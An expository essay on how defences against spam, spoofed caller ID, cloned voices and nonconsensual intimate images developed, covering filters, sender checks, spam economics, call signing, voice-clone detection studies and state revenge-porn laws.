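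The filter also improves with use, because its counts change whenever someone marks a message as spam or moves one out of the spam folder. To get past filters, spammers misspelled words, padded their messages with innocent text, put the sales pitch in a picture and used software to make every message different. They also sent more messages, since a spammer who loses half his readers to a filter can make up the loss by sending twice as many. The total volume of spam could therefore keep rising while people saw less of it.

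### Checking the sender and cutting off botnets

Email's original design lets a sender write any address in the "From" line, so a fraudster can pose as a bank. Engineers developed three checks that use records published online by the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address. With SPF, the owner lists the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiver uses a published key to confirm that the domain signed the message and nobody altered it on the way. A message can pass either check with a different domain from the one in the "From" line. DMARC, which a group of large companies published in 2012, requires the two domains to match. It also lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

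These checks establish which domain sent a message, but not whether its owner is honest. A criminal can register a domain that looks like a bank's and pass all three. The checks also spread slowly, because a domain owner who adopts them mostly protects other people. Google and Yahoo did not require all three from bulk senders until 2024.

Other defenders targeted the botnets. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian firm that hosted the computers controlling several botnets. The world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but it recovered within months as the operators moved elsewhere. In 2011, Microsoft obtained a court order and seized the servers that controlled Rustock, then one of the largest botnets.

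### What spammers earned

Kanich and colleagues made the best measurement of spam's earnings by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. They let it infect eight computers under their control, which then passed orders from Storm's operators to the machines that sent its spam. The researchers changed the links in those orders so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website. The copy of Storm's online pharmacy recorded what visitors wanted to buy and showed an error page when they tried to pay. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards to trick people into installing its software, which the researchers replaced with a harmless program that reported when somebody ran it.

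| | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy sent about 12.4 million messages for each attempted purchase. The 28 orders totalled $2,731.88 over 26 days, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. The researchers estimated that they saw about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million over a full year. Hiring someone to send the messages they saw would have cost more than $25,000. They therefore suspected that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves, with profit margins thin enough that a new defence could hurt them. They warned strongly against applying their rates to other spam.

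The researchers also tested spam filters by adding their own accounts to Storm's mailing lists. Gmail put about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy messages in the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about 131. Many smaller domains seemed to have no effective defence. So by 2008, fourteen years after Canter and Siegel, customers of the big providers were well protected against this kind of spam, but many other people were not.

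### The banks

A spam business can survive on a few dozen buyers in hundreds of millions, but it needs a way to take their payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced everything a spammer needs to get from an email to a payment. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, herbal products, copied watches and pirated software. One email advertising Viagra came from the Grum botnet. Its link used a domain registered in Russia and led to a web server in Brazil, the payment page was in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

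Defenders could break this chain at any link, but spammers could replace most of the links cheaply. A new domain cost as little as a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies. Banks were much scarcer. The 76 orders for which the researchers got payment details had gone through only 13 banks, and three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in spam. A merchant who lost his account needed days or weeks to open another. He could also lose the money the bank had held back to cover refunds, a loss that Savage (2013), one of the researchers, called a "big deal".

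Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing those banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Companies whose products the spammers copied soon tried a version of this by buying from a spammer's site, identifying the bank that took the payment and complaining to Visa. The card networks' contracts already forbade merchants to sell goods that were illegal in the buyer's country, and a bank that ignored a complaint risked a fine (Krebs on Security, 2012). Krebs found that accounts usually closed within a month of a complaint (quoted in Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*).

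*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales networks through two years of this pressure. Credit-card sales of counterfeit software collapsed because the software's owners persistently pursued the sellers. Complaints about medicines were less careful and did less damage, though some pharmacy networks closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment. The sellers adapted too. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that screened out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

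This remedy works only against spam that sells something. A phisher, who tricks people into giving up a password or making a payment, does not need a merchant account with Visa.

### What the law added

The United States passed its main spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act, in December 2003. It allowed unsolicited commercial email but banned false sender details and misleading subject lines, and it required a postal address and a working way to opt out. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and internet providers could enforce it, but ordinary recipients could not sue. It also overrode most state spam laws, including a stricter California law that would have required consent in advance.

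Companies with reputations to protect mostly complied with the law, which is why their newsletters have an unsubscribe link. Clearer rules for legitimate bulk mail may also have made it easier for providers to treat the rest as suspect. The law did much less to stop criminals, and spam's share of email kept rising for several years after it passed. The seller of the Viagra pills depended on companies in at least five countries, most of them beyond the reach of an American regulator. Authorities closed some operations, including a large international network that the Federal Trade Commission shut down in 2008. But the campaign against payment accounts did not need a law about email, because it relied on trademark law, drug law and Visa's contracts.

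### The cost and who paid it

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so spam cost society roughly $100 for every dollar it earned. The cost estimate combines the time people lose to spam that gets past their filters with spending on technology (Digitopoly, *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, 2012). The revenue estimate draws on studies by researchers who infiltrated spammers' operations.

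Both figures are rough. Digitopoly, whose author discussed the paper at a conference, puts the revenue at about $300 million, which would make the ratio of costs to revenue about 67 to 1. The comparison also counts worldwide revenue but only American costs, so it leaves out losses elsewhere. Even so, the costs would far exceed the revenue after any plausible correction.

The estimate was made after most of the defences were in place, and it includes their cost. Rao and Reiley note that the figure would have been much higher if firms had not invested in these defences. Spam therefore cost Americans billions of dollars a year even after successful adaptation. Those who bore the cost had no say in it, and hardly any of them got anything in return from spammers. Recipients lost time, and providers and employers paid for filters and servers and passed the expense on to customers.

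Spam has fallen from a peak of well over 80% of email to a little under half, according to the security company Kaspersky. The most expensive harm now comes from a small number of deceptive messages. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion of losses in 2024 from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier and redirects a payment. The total must be higher, since many victims don't report the crime.

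Filters also cause harm when they hide a job offer or a hospital appointment. If a filter wrongly removes one good message in a thousand, somebody who receives 40 good messages a day loses about 15 a year and may never know. Newer technology has not removed the problem. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two large language models on phishing, spam and legitimate emails. The models recognised phishing well but struggled to separate spam from legitimate mail, because the distinction is partly a matter of taste.

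People also depend on a handful of companies to decide which emails reach them. Google and Microsoft can filter well because they see so much mail, which gives everyone else a reason to move to them. They may reject messages from someone who runs her own mail server, and she has little chance to appeal.

### Why the defences worked

Three features of spam made this adaptation possible. A single message did very little harm, so defenders could let millions through while they learned. Recipients could see each mistake and correct it with one click, which gave defenders constant feedback. And a few intermediaries could protect everyone else, since nearly all mail passes through a provider and nearly all card payments pass through Visa or Mastercard. The mail providers also had reason to act, because spam filled their servers and drove away customers.

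Under these conditions, trial and error works as Wildavsky said it should. The history also supports the view that experience prompts defences better than warnings do, since Postel's memo changed nothing and major changes came only with the flood of spam. But it does not show that the flood was necessary, because engineers could have built sender checks into email when it had a few thousand users, at a small fraction of what it later cost to add them.

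### AI-written spam and phishing

Spammers took up language models quickly. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails caught by Barracuda. They calibrated their detection methods on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam (TechRepublic, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) but only about 14% of the business email compromise messages. The sample excludes emails that Barracuda missed, so the share among emails that reached their victims could be different.

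The lead author, Wei Hao, told Columbia Engineering that spammers mainly used AI to correct their grammar and get past filters, and had not changed their strategies. His supervisor, Asaf Cidon, told TechRepublic that nobody needed to worry yet about AI-generated spam, as long as it remained text. Rewording weakens older filters that rely on keywords and fixed rules, but defenders can train new filters on AI-written mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites one that caught 98.96% of the AI-written phishing in its test.

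Personalised phishing, or spear phishing, is more worrying. It works better than mass phishing but used to require someone to research each victim. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI removes the need for a person to do this research. As part of a university's security training, they sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people. For the AI-personalised emails, they started with only an email address. Software searched the web for the address and read the first five results, then language models wrote a short profile of the person and an email based on it.

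Generic emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, whether a person or a model had written them. AI-personalised emails got 10.0%, and emails personalised by hand got 24.2%. So AI gave no advantage in writing generic messages, which may be why its spread through ordinary spam has changed so little. Its advantage was that it could personalise messages for about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents a click. The researchers consider their result a lower bound, since they used only freely downloadable models on their own computers and did not try to optimise the attack. The experiment also did not measure how many of the people who clicked would have gone on to give up a password or money.

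Developers' safeguards make it somewhat harder to produce phishing emails with a language model. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) obtained about 300 phishing emails from ChatGPT and Llama but judged only 88 convincing enough to use. That would slow down an amateur, but 88 is plenty for someone who can copy the best one, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

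Personalised phishing also lacks some of the features that made ordinary spam manageable. One successful message can open an entire organisation to an attacker, so defenders can't simply rely on learning from the messages they miss. If every target receives a different email, one person's report does less to protect the next. Providers can still check the sender and the links, but Czybik and colleagues conclude that filtering alone will not be enough. They recommend publishing less personal information alongside email addresses, training people on personalised examples and limiting the damage one mistaken click can do. Training may not work for those who need it most. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* cites research finding that people who had fallen for earlier phishing campaigns were two to three times as susceptible to AI-written phishing, even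 after awareness training.

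## Caller ID spoofing and cloned voices

Phone companies can't screen calls by their content, as email providers can with messages, because they have to put a call through before anyone speaks. They can judge a call only by its number, its route and the caller's record, and callers can fake the number, which is called spoofing. Spoofing became cheap more than twenty years ago, and American phone companies still can't reliably detect it.

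### Why callers can choose their own number

Caller ID reached American homes in the late 1980s, when a few large companies ran most of the network and trusted one another to pass on the right number. They also let business customers supply the number themselves. A hospital, for example, usually wants calls from all its desk phones to show its switchboard's number. Its equipment can still legally spoof that number on each call, and the companies along the route copy it without checking.

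Abuse of caller ID was uncommon while it required a business line and costly equipment. Internet calling removed both obstacles in the early 2000s. Anyone with a computer and an account at a small internet phone company could enter any number as their caller ID. A program could also play a recorded message to thousands of people at once for a fraction of a cent each. In the last three months of 2016, Adrian Abramovich, a Florida marketer, made almost 97 million of these robocalls to sell holidays. His software showed each person a number with their own area code, so the call seemed to come from a neighbour. The calls also disrupted a paging network that hospitals used to reach doctors.

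Congress had already banned deceptive spoofing in the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010. The ban covers anyone who knowingly sends false caller ID to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, so a hospital can still display its switchboard number. But the Act did not give phone companies a way to recognise false numbers, and regulators still had to find spoofers in order to punish them.

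The TRACED Act of 2019 dealt with both problems. According to the *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, the Act gave the agency four years instead of two to bring a spoofing case. It also let the FCC propose fines for illegal robocalls without first warning the caller. The Act required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system of digital signatures, and large companies had to have it running by June 2021.

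### What a signature proves

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes how the system works. The company that puts a call onto the network writes a short digital record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade called an attestation. It signs the record, much as a mail server signs an email under DKIM, and the company at the other end checks the signature. The grade depends on what the signing company knows:

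| Attestation | Has it identified its customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No | No |

A valid signature proves that a particular phone company vouched for the call and that nobody changed the record on the way. Like the sender checks on email, it doesn't prove that the caller is honest. A fraudster who sets up a company and rents a number in its name may properly receive an A. The signature also doesn't prove that the phone company did its checks, or show who is speaking.

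Many calls lose their signature along the way because it can travel only over internet-based networks, and older switches drop it. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* found that only 44.4% of calls still had a signature when they arrived, which the company, a seller of call-signing software, attributes to older equipment on the route. Even a few old switches can remove many signatures, since a call may cross several links. If a call crosses three links, and each link is modern 76% of the time, the signature survives with probability 0.76³, or about 44%. For 90% of calls to arrive with their signatures, each link would have to be modern about 96.5% of the time.

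The rules put little pressure on the owners of old switches. The eCFR's *Caller ID authentication in non-IP networks*, part of the federal code, gave them until June 2021 either to upgrade or to be ready to show that they were helping to develop a solution.

Calls from abroad leave another gap. A call centre overseas can send a call that displays a Chicago number. The American company that receives it, called a gateway, usually can't tell whether the caller has a right to use that number, so it signs the call with a C. Many legitimate calls also get a C, so phone companies can't simply block every call with one. The FCC didn't extend the signing requirement to gateways until 2022, or to other companies in the middle of a call's route until 2023.

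The worst problem is that many companies give an A to calls that don't deserve one. Numeracle, a caller-identity company that sells a remedy for this problem, reported in a filing cited by the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carried an A. That figure must include some callers who had rented their numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. This is stronger evidence, because none of those callers had a right to the numbers they displayed.

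Some of these grades are honest mistakes. A customer may get her number from one company and place her calls through another, which has no record that the number is hers. Or she may buy service through a reseller, so the company that signs her calls knows only the reseller.

### Robocalls, complaints and fines

The signing requirement did not noticeably reduce the number of robocalls. The first column of figures below comes from YouMail, a company that sells robocall blocking, and includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders. The other columns count complaints to the FCC.

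| Year | Robocalls (billions) | Complaints about deceptive caller ID | Complaints about calls to people on the Do Not Call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 46 | 53,763 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 51 | 57,075 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 50 | 39,744 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 55 | 31,594 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 53 | 29,180 | 73,028 |

Robocalls peaked in 2019 at about 58 billion. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) implies a yearly rate of about 51 billion, the same as in 2021. The share of unwanted calls may have fallen, since the Detroit radio station WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reports that unwanted calls are declining, though scammers still make money from them.

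Complaints about deceptive caller ID fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024. Signing may explain part of the drop, but people may also have stopped bothering to complain. Robocallers have also found another method, since a caller with a supply of real numbers has less need to fake one. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) said they were getting around the protections by using the many internet phone companies that have direct access to numbers.

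Americans' reported losses to scams that began with a phone call rose from $436 million in 2020 to $948 million in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026, a coalition of attorneys general from all fifty states pressed the FCC for stronger rules. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports that the coalition put the 2025 total at 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts and $2 billion in losses.

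The FCC has imposed large fines and collected almost nothing. By early 2019 it had ordered robocallers to pay $208.4 million and had received $6,790, the *Wall Street Journal* found. Abramovich's fine was $120 million. The FCC can't sue for the money itself, so it refers unpaid fines to the Justice Department. Its report to Congress lists ten such referrals between 2018 and 2024, totaling more than $900 million, and states that neither agency collected anything in 2024. Robocallers often work through shell companies or from abroad, and many have spent the money by the time a fine arrives.

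### Not answering the phone

People began screening their calls without waiting for the phone companies to act. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Americans said they generally answered their mobile phone when an unknown number called. Most of the others let the call go to voicemail and checked for a message. Phone makers also built call screening into their products. In 2019 Apple added a setting that silences unknown callers, and in 2025 it added one that asks them for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings.

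Ignoring calls from unknown numbers is free, takes effect at once and needs nobody else's cooperation. But it blocks honest strangers as well as scammers. A clinic calling with a test result often shows up as an unfamiliar number. If the patient doesn't answer, a nurse has to leave a message, usually a vague one to protect the patient's privacy, and then try to be available when the patient calls back. If the clinic is offering a cancelled appointment, the slot may go to somebody else or go unused. Health departments had the same trouble during the Covid-19 pandemic when they called to warn people that they had been exposed.

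Automatic blocking can cause similar harm. Convo, a company that provides sign-language interpreters for phone calls, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive a C and that phone companies might then block them or label them as spam. A deaf person could lose access to the phone network without having done anything wrong.

Honest businesses have started paying for services that display their name and logo when they call, to win back some of the trust that ordinary caller ID gave them in 1995. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025) would require phone companies to send a verified name with some calls, so that people could decide whether to answer.

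### OpenAI's warning about cloned voices

People who no longer trust caller ID can still recognise the voice of someone they know, but voice cloning undermines this check too. In March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. Doctors had used it to recreate the voice a young patient had lost to a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for school.

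OpenAI wanted to start a conversation about "how society can adapt to these new capabilities". It held back wide release of its voice-cloning model and gave it to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. To help society prepare, it also suggested that banks stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, that governments explore policies to protect people's voices, that the public learn what AI can do, and that developers speed up work on tracing where recordings come from.

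OpenAI called for society to adapt to cloned voices while restricting the capability itself. Its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes an early prototype as part of the company's programme of iterative deployment, but OpenAI had been using the prototype since the summer of 2023 to show policymakers what was coming. This counts against the premise that adaptation requires release, because policymakers could start preparing without one.

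Even so, preparation was slow. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some banks still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. The demonstration and blog post sixteen months earlier had not persuaded all banks to stop.

OpenAI has loosened the restriction only a little. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, but only for eligible customers. OpenAI's current developer guide requires the speaker to record a set consent sentence in the same voice as the sample.

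Other companies released voice-cloning tools without waiting. ElevenLabs opened its service to the public in January 2023, and within days users were making celebrities appear to say hateful things. The company responded by limiting cloning to paying customers, but it charged as little as $5 a month. Other developers released models that anyone could download and run without supervision. OpenAI's caution therefore protected people from its own product but did little to stop fraudsters from cloning voices.

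### The New Hampshire robocall

Two months before OpenAI's post, thousands of New Hampshire voters answered calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them not to vote in the coming primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, paid a magician $150 for the recording, which the magician made with ElevenLabs. Kramer later said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

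The call combined a cloned voice with the spoofed number of a well-known local political figure who had nothing to do with it. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that signed the calls, gave 3,978 of them an A because its customer had certified that he was entitled to the numbers he used. STIR/SHAKEN therefore made the calls look more trustworthy than they would have with no signature.

The FCC ruled within three weeks that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also covers voices made by AI, so callers generally need consent to use them. It could act this quickly partly because it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months before the incident. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer did not pay, and the FCC referred his case to the Justice Department in December 2024. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him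 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

The ruling settled the legal question, but the law had never been the main obstacle. Kramer's call already broke the ban on deceptive spoofing, and a scammer who calls victims individually is committing fraud whatever voice he uses.

### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues used the same ElevenLabs service to clone the voices of 220 people. In one experiment, 304 volunteers heard pairs of clips and judged whether both speakers were the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they typically answered "same" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical rate was 11%. In a second experiment, 300 volunteers heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared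 with the 50% expected from guessing.

Other researchers found clones even harder to detect. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked 50 people to judge 40 human voices and clones of the same speakers. The listeners labelled 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones as human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were much better at recognising artificial voices that did not imitate a particular person.

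A scam call adds urgency and a story. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had people and a commercial speech program read the same scam scripts, including every "um" and "uh". Listeners correctly judged whether a clip was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and were often confident when they were wrong. But the study had only 22 listeners and a handful of voices, so the result may depend on the particular voices used.

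None of these studies tested the case that matters most in family scams, where the listener knows the speaker well. A mother might notice something wrong in a clone of her son's voice that strangers would miss. But she would hear it over a phone line, probably while frightened, and without having been told to listen for fakes.

Practice helps people detect fake speech a little. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged recordings and learned the right answer after each one. Accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than fifteen, then stopped improving. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech without improving their judgements.

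An earlier version of the game ran in 2021. Players recognised 72.9% of the fakes then and 71.2% in the new version, even though the fakes had improved. But accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. If so, listeners have adapted to cloning much as people adapted to spoofing, by trusting honest callers less.

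Lavan and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. Their listeners labelled 81% of the human voices as human when the artificial voices in the test were easy to spot, but only 62% of the same recordings when the test contained clones. Under either explanation, good fakes make people more likely to doubt real voices, but players of the 2026 game may have done so because the fakes in the game were better, without having become warier in daily life.

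A false recording can do serious damage before anyone disproves it. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an AI-generated recording in which a Maryland high-school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school district put him on leave, and police guarded his home because of threats to him and his family.

### What cloned voices have cost

The FBI (2026) received reports of more than $20 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025. AI-related scams, which it counted separately for the first time that year, accounted for $893 million, about 4% of the total. Older adults lost $352 million, or 39% of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

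Cloned voices account for only a small part of these losses. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble cost victims a little over $5 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Businesses lost more than $30 million to fraud that used AI-written emails or cloned voices. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports that the family scams used to target mainly grandparents, but criminals now imitate a wider range of relatives and friends. The age figures cover all AI-related scams, so they don't show how old the victims of voice cloning were.

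The $5 million figure could be too low or too high. Many victims are too ashamed to report a scam, and some never learn that the voice was artificial. Others may blame a clone when they heard a stranger crying into a bad line, a trick that fooled grandparents long before AI. Even if the true figure were twenty times higher, it would be small beside the losses from fake investments. But a family that wires its savings to a stranger still suffers badly, and probably won't get the money back.

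The best defences work however good the clones become, because they don't require anyone to detect a fake. A spoofed number changes only what the phone displays, so a mother who hangs up and dials her son's usual number will reach his real phone. The FBI also advises families to agree on a secret word. Both methods work only if people remember them in a panic.

### Adaptation that depends on many firms

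A family can quickly agree on a secret word, and a bank can stop accepting voiceprints without asking other banks. Authenticating caller ID requires thousands of phone companies to act together, and they have taken far longer. Spoofing was on sale to the public by about 2005. Engineers began work on the signing standard in 2013, and in 2018 the industry set up a body, the STI-GA, to govern it. According to STI-GA (2026), the system was left to the industry partly because the industry could react quickly. Congress called for "speedy implementation" in 2019. In May 2026, the FCC was still proposing ways to make the signatures trustworthy, although companies had been installing the system for about five years, as Trusty (2026) noted in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*.

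The law caused some of the delay. Until 2017, American phone companies generally could not block a suspicious call unless the customer had asked them to, because they had a legal duty to connect every call, which email providers never had.

Incentives explain more of it. A phone company that checks its callers carefully turns away business and mostly protects other companies' customers. As Numeracle told the FCC, the companies where calls begin earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Spoofers look for the laxest company, so they can get through even if most of the industry behaves well. As of April 2026, 10,872 companies had filed plans in the FCC's robocall database.

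The bad traffic is much more concentrated than that number suggests. ZipDX, a conferencing company that investigates robocalls, told the FCC that 25 companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. This resembles the spam trade, where three banks handled almost all the payments. But Visa could fine a bank that ignored complaints, and no phone company has that power over the others. SK Teleco kept sending scam calls through its partners' networks even after investigators had repeatedly traced such calls to it and told the partners. The proposed rules would require every company to investigate the companies it accepts calls from and to keep illegal calls off its network. They would take effect at least a year after the FCC publishes the final version.

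So anyone who predicts that society will adapt to a capability needs to say who has to act and what they would gain. Tracing the origin of artificial voices, the last of OpenAI's four suggestions, depends on many firms, as call signing does. It would work well if every voice program marked its output, but fraudsters can choose a program that doesn't, just as robocallers choose phone companies that don't check. A downloadable model makes evasion even easier, because fraudsters can remove the mark themselves.

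## Laws against sharing intimate images without consent

Defences against altered photographs and cloned voices are meant to help people tell real from fake. They don't help a woman whose former partner posts a real nude picture of her, because everyone already believes it is real. She needs somebody to take it down and people to stop blaming her for posing for it. American law gave victims little help until the 2010s, and it changed mainly because they campaigned.

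Sharing intimate images without consent is popularly called "revenge porn". Many researchers and campaigners prefer the term "intimate image abuse" for creating or sharing sexual images of a person without consent, because many of the people who do it are not seeking revenge.

### Websites built for the purpose

People shared intimate images without consent before the internet existed. In 1980 *Hustler* printed a nude photograph of LaJuan Wood, a Texas woman. A neighbour had stolen it from her home and submitted it with a forged consent form. She sued the magazine and won $150,000.

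Thirty years later, phones had cameras and anyone could upload a picture anonymously. In 2010 Hunter Moore, a Californian, opened Is Anyone Up?, a website that published nude pictures sent in by users, often with the name and social media profile of the person shown. Moore sold advertising on the site and boasted about the misery he caused. Kevin Bollaert of San Diego ran a similar site that posted more than 10,000 pictures. He charged victims up to $350 to have their pictures removed through a second site, which he presented as an independent service.

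In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, Citron and Franks (2014) describe the case of a woman they call Jane, who let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he promised to keep the pictures to himself. After they broke up, he posted one with her contact details, and strangers wrote and phoned to ask for sex. The police told her they could do nothing, because harassment law required a repeated course of conduct and he had posted the picture only once.

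### The gaps in the law

Other victims got similar answers. In New York, Ian Barber allegedly posted naked pictures of his girlfriend on Twitter and sent them to her sister and her employer. In 2014 a judge called this reprehensible but dismissed every charge. The harassment law required that he send the pictures to the woman herself, which he had not done, and prosecutors did not allege that he had obtained them unlawfully.

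Copyright gave some victims a way to get pictures removed. Whoever takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a woman who had photographed herself could demand that a website delete her picture. If her boyfriend had taken it, he owned the copyright. A hostile site could ignore the demand. Before she could sue, she generally had to register the picture with the US Copyright Office, which meant sending the government a copy.

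Suing the website for the harm itself was harder still. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, protects online services from most civil liability for what their users post. Hollie Toups and other Texas women sued a revenge-porn site and its host, GoDaddy, but in 2014 a Texas appeals court threw out the claims against GoDaddy because of Section 230. A victim could still sue the man who posted the picture if she could identify him and pay a lawyer, but he often had no money for damages, and the case drew more attention to the picture.

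To stop the websites, prosecutors had to charge their operators with other crimes. Moore went to prison for two and a half years because he had paid a man to break into people's email accounts and steal pictures. Bollaert received an 18-year sentence, later reduced, for identity theft and extortion. If both men had only published what users sent them and charged nothing for removal, they might have stayed in business.

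### The campaign for a criminal law

One of the stolen pictures on Moore's site showed the daughter of Charlotte Laws, a Californian writer. Her daughter had never sent it to anyone. In 2012 Laws tracked down dozens of other victims and took her evidence to the FBI. The same year Holly Jacobs, a graduate student in Florida, started a campaign called End Revenge Porn. Her pictures had spread so widely that she changed her name. She then helped found the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which lobbied state legislatures and advised them on drafting laws.

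The campaigners had to persuade people that a victim who had taken or posed for the picture was still a victim. Citron and Franks, two law professors who worked with them, argued that consent depends on context. A woman who sends her partner a picture agrees only that he may see it. People accept this principle elsewhere, for example when a patient shows a doctor a rash. Citron and Franks compared the usual advice, "don't take such pictures", to the way police and employers once dismissed domestic violence and workplace sexual harassment as private matters that women should avoid or put up with.

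They wanted a criminal law because civil suits were expensive and rarely deterred people with nothing to lose. They also thought only a criminal penalty would express how seriously society condemned the conduct. The crime they proposed covered only people who knowingly disclosed a sexual image without consent, with exceptions for matters of public interest and for nudity in public or commercial settings.

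This adjustment differed from the one that followed the Kodak, when people mostly got used to snapshots. Victims wanted people to become less tolerant of those who shared intimate images without consent. If leaked pictures had instead become so common that no employer cared about them, the damage to careers might have been smaller, but the person in the picture would still have had no say over who saw it.

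New Jersey already had a suitable law. In 2004 it had made disclosing a sexual image of someone without their consent a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, though its legislators were thinking mainly of hidden cameras. California passed a much weaker law in October 2013, with a penalty of up to six months in jail. It applied only if the person who shared the picture had also taken it and had meant to cause serious distress. According to the campaigners' own survey, most victims had taken the pictures themselves, so the law did not protect them until California amended it a year later.

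Other states followed quickly. Citron, quoted by the Texas law firm Bennett & Bennett (2015), counted seven states with a criminal law in April 2014 and another 18 with bills pending. Massachusetts became the 49th state with such a law in June 2024, and South Carolina became the last in May 2025, 15 years after Moore opened his site and 21 years after New Jersey provided a text that other states could copy. As with Abigail Roberson and the flour posters, legislators acted after victims had made the harm public.

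### The free-speech challenge

Publishing a photograph is a form of speech, so defendants argued that these laws violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution. American courts allow governments to punish a few kinds of speech, such as obscenity and true threats, but the Supreme Court has been very reluctant to add new ones. Bennett & Bennett's *Are Statutes Criminalizing Revenge Porn Constitutional* made this point against Citron, who had argued that speech on purely private matters gets weaker protection. They replied that the Court had relied on that distinction only in civil cases, never to decide whether a government could make speech a crime.

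Vermont's supreme court upheld the state's law in *State v. VanBuren* (2018). Rebekah VanBuren had found nude pictures that another woman had sent to a man through Facebook, and she allegedly posted them publicly on his page and tagged the woman. The court applied strict scrutiny rather than create a new category of unprotected speech. Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law that restricts speech, and it requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The court found that the law met this test because it protected privacy in matters of no public concern and punished only people who knew they had no consent and meant to harm, harass or coerce.

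But in 2019 the court agreed that the charge against VanBuren had to be dropped, because prosecutors had not shown that the woman in the pictures could reasonably expect the man she sent them to to keep them private. The two were not in a relationship when she sent them.

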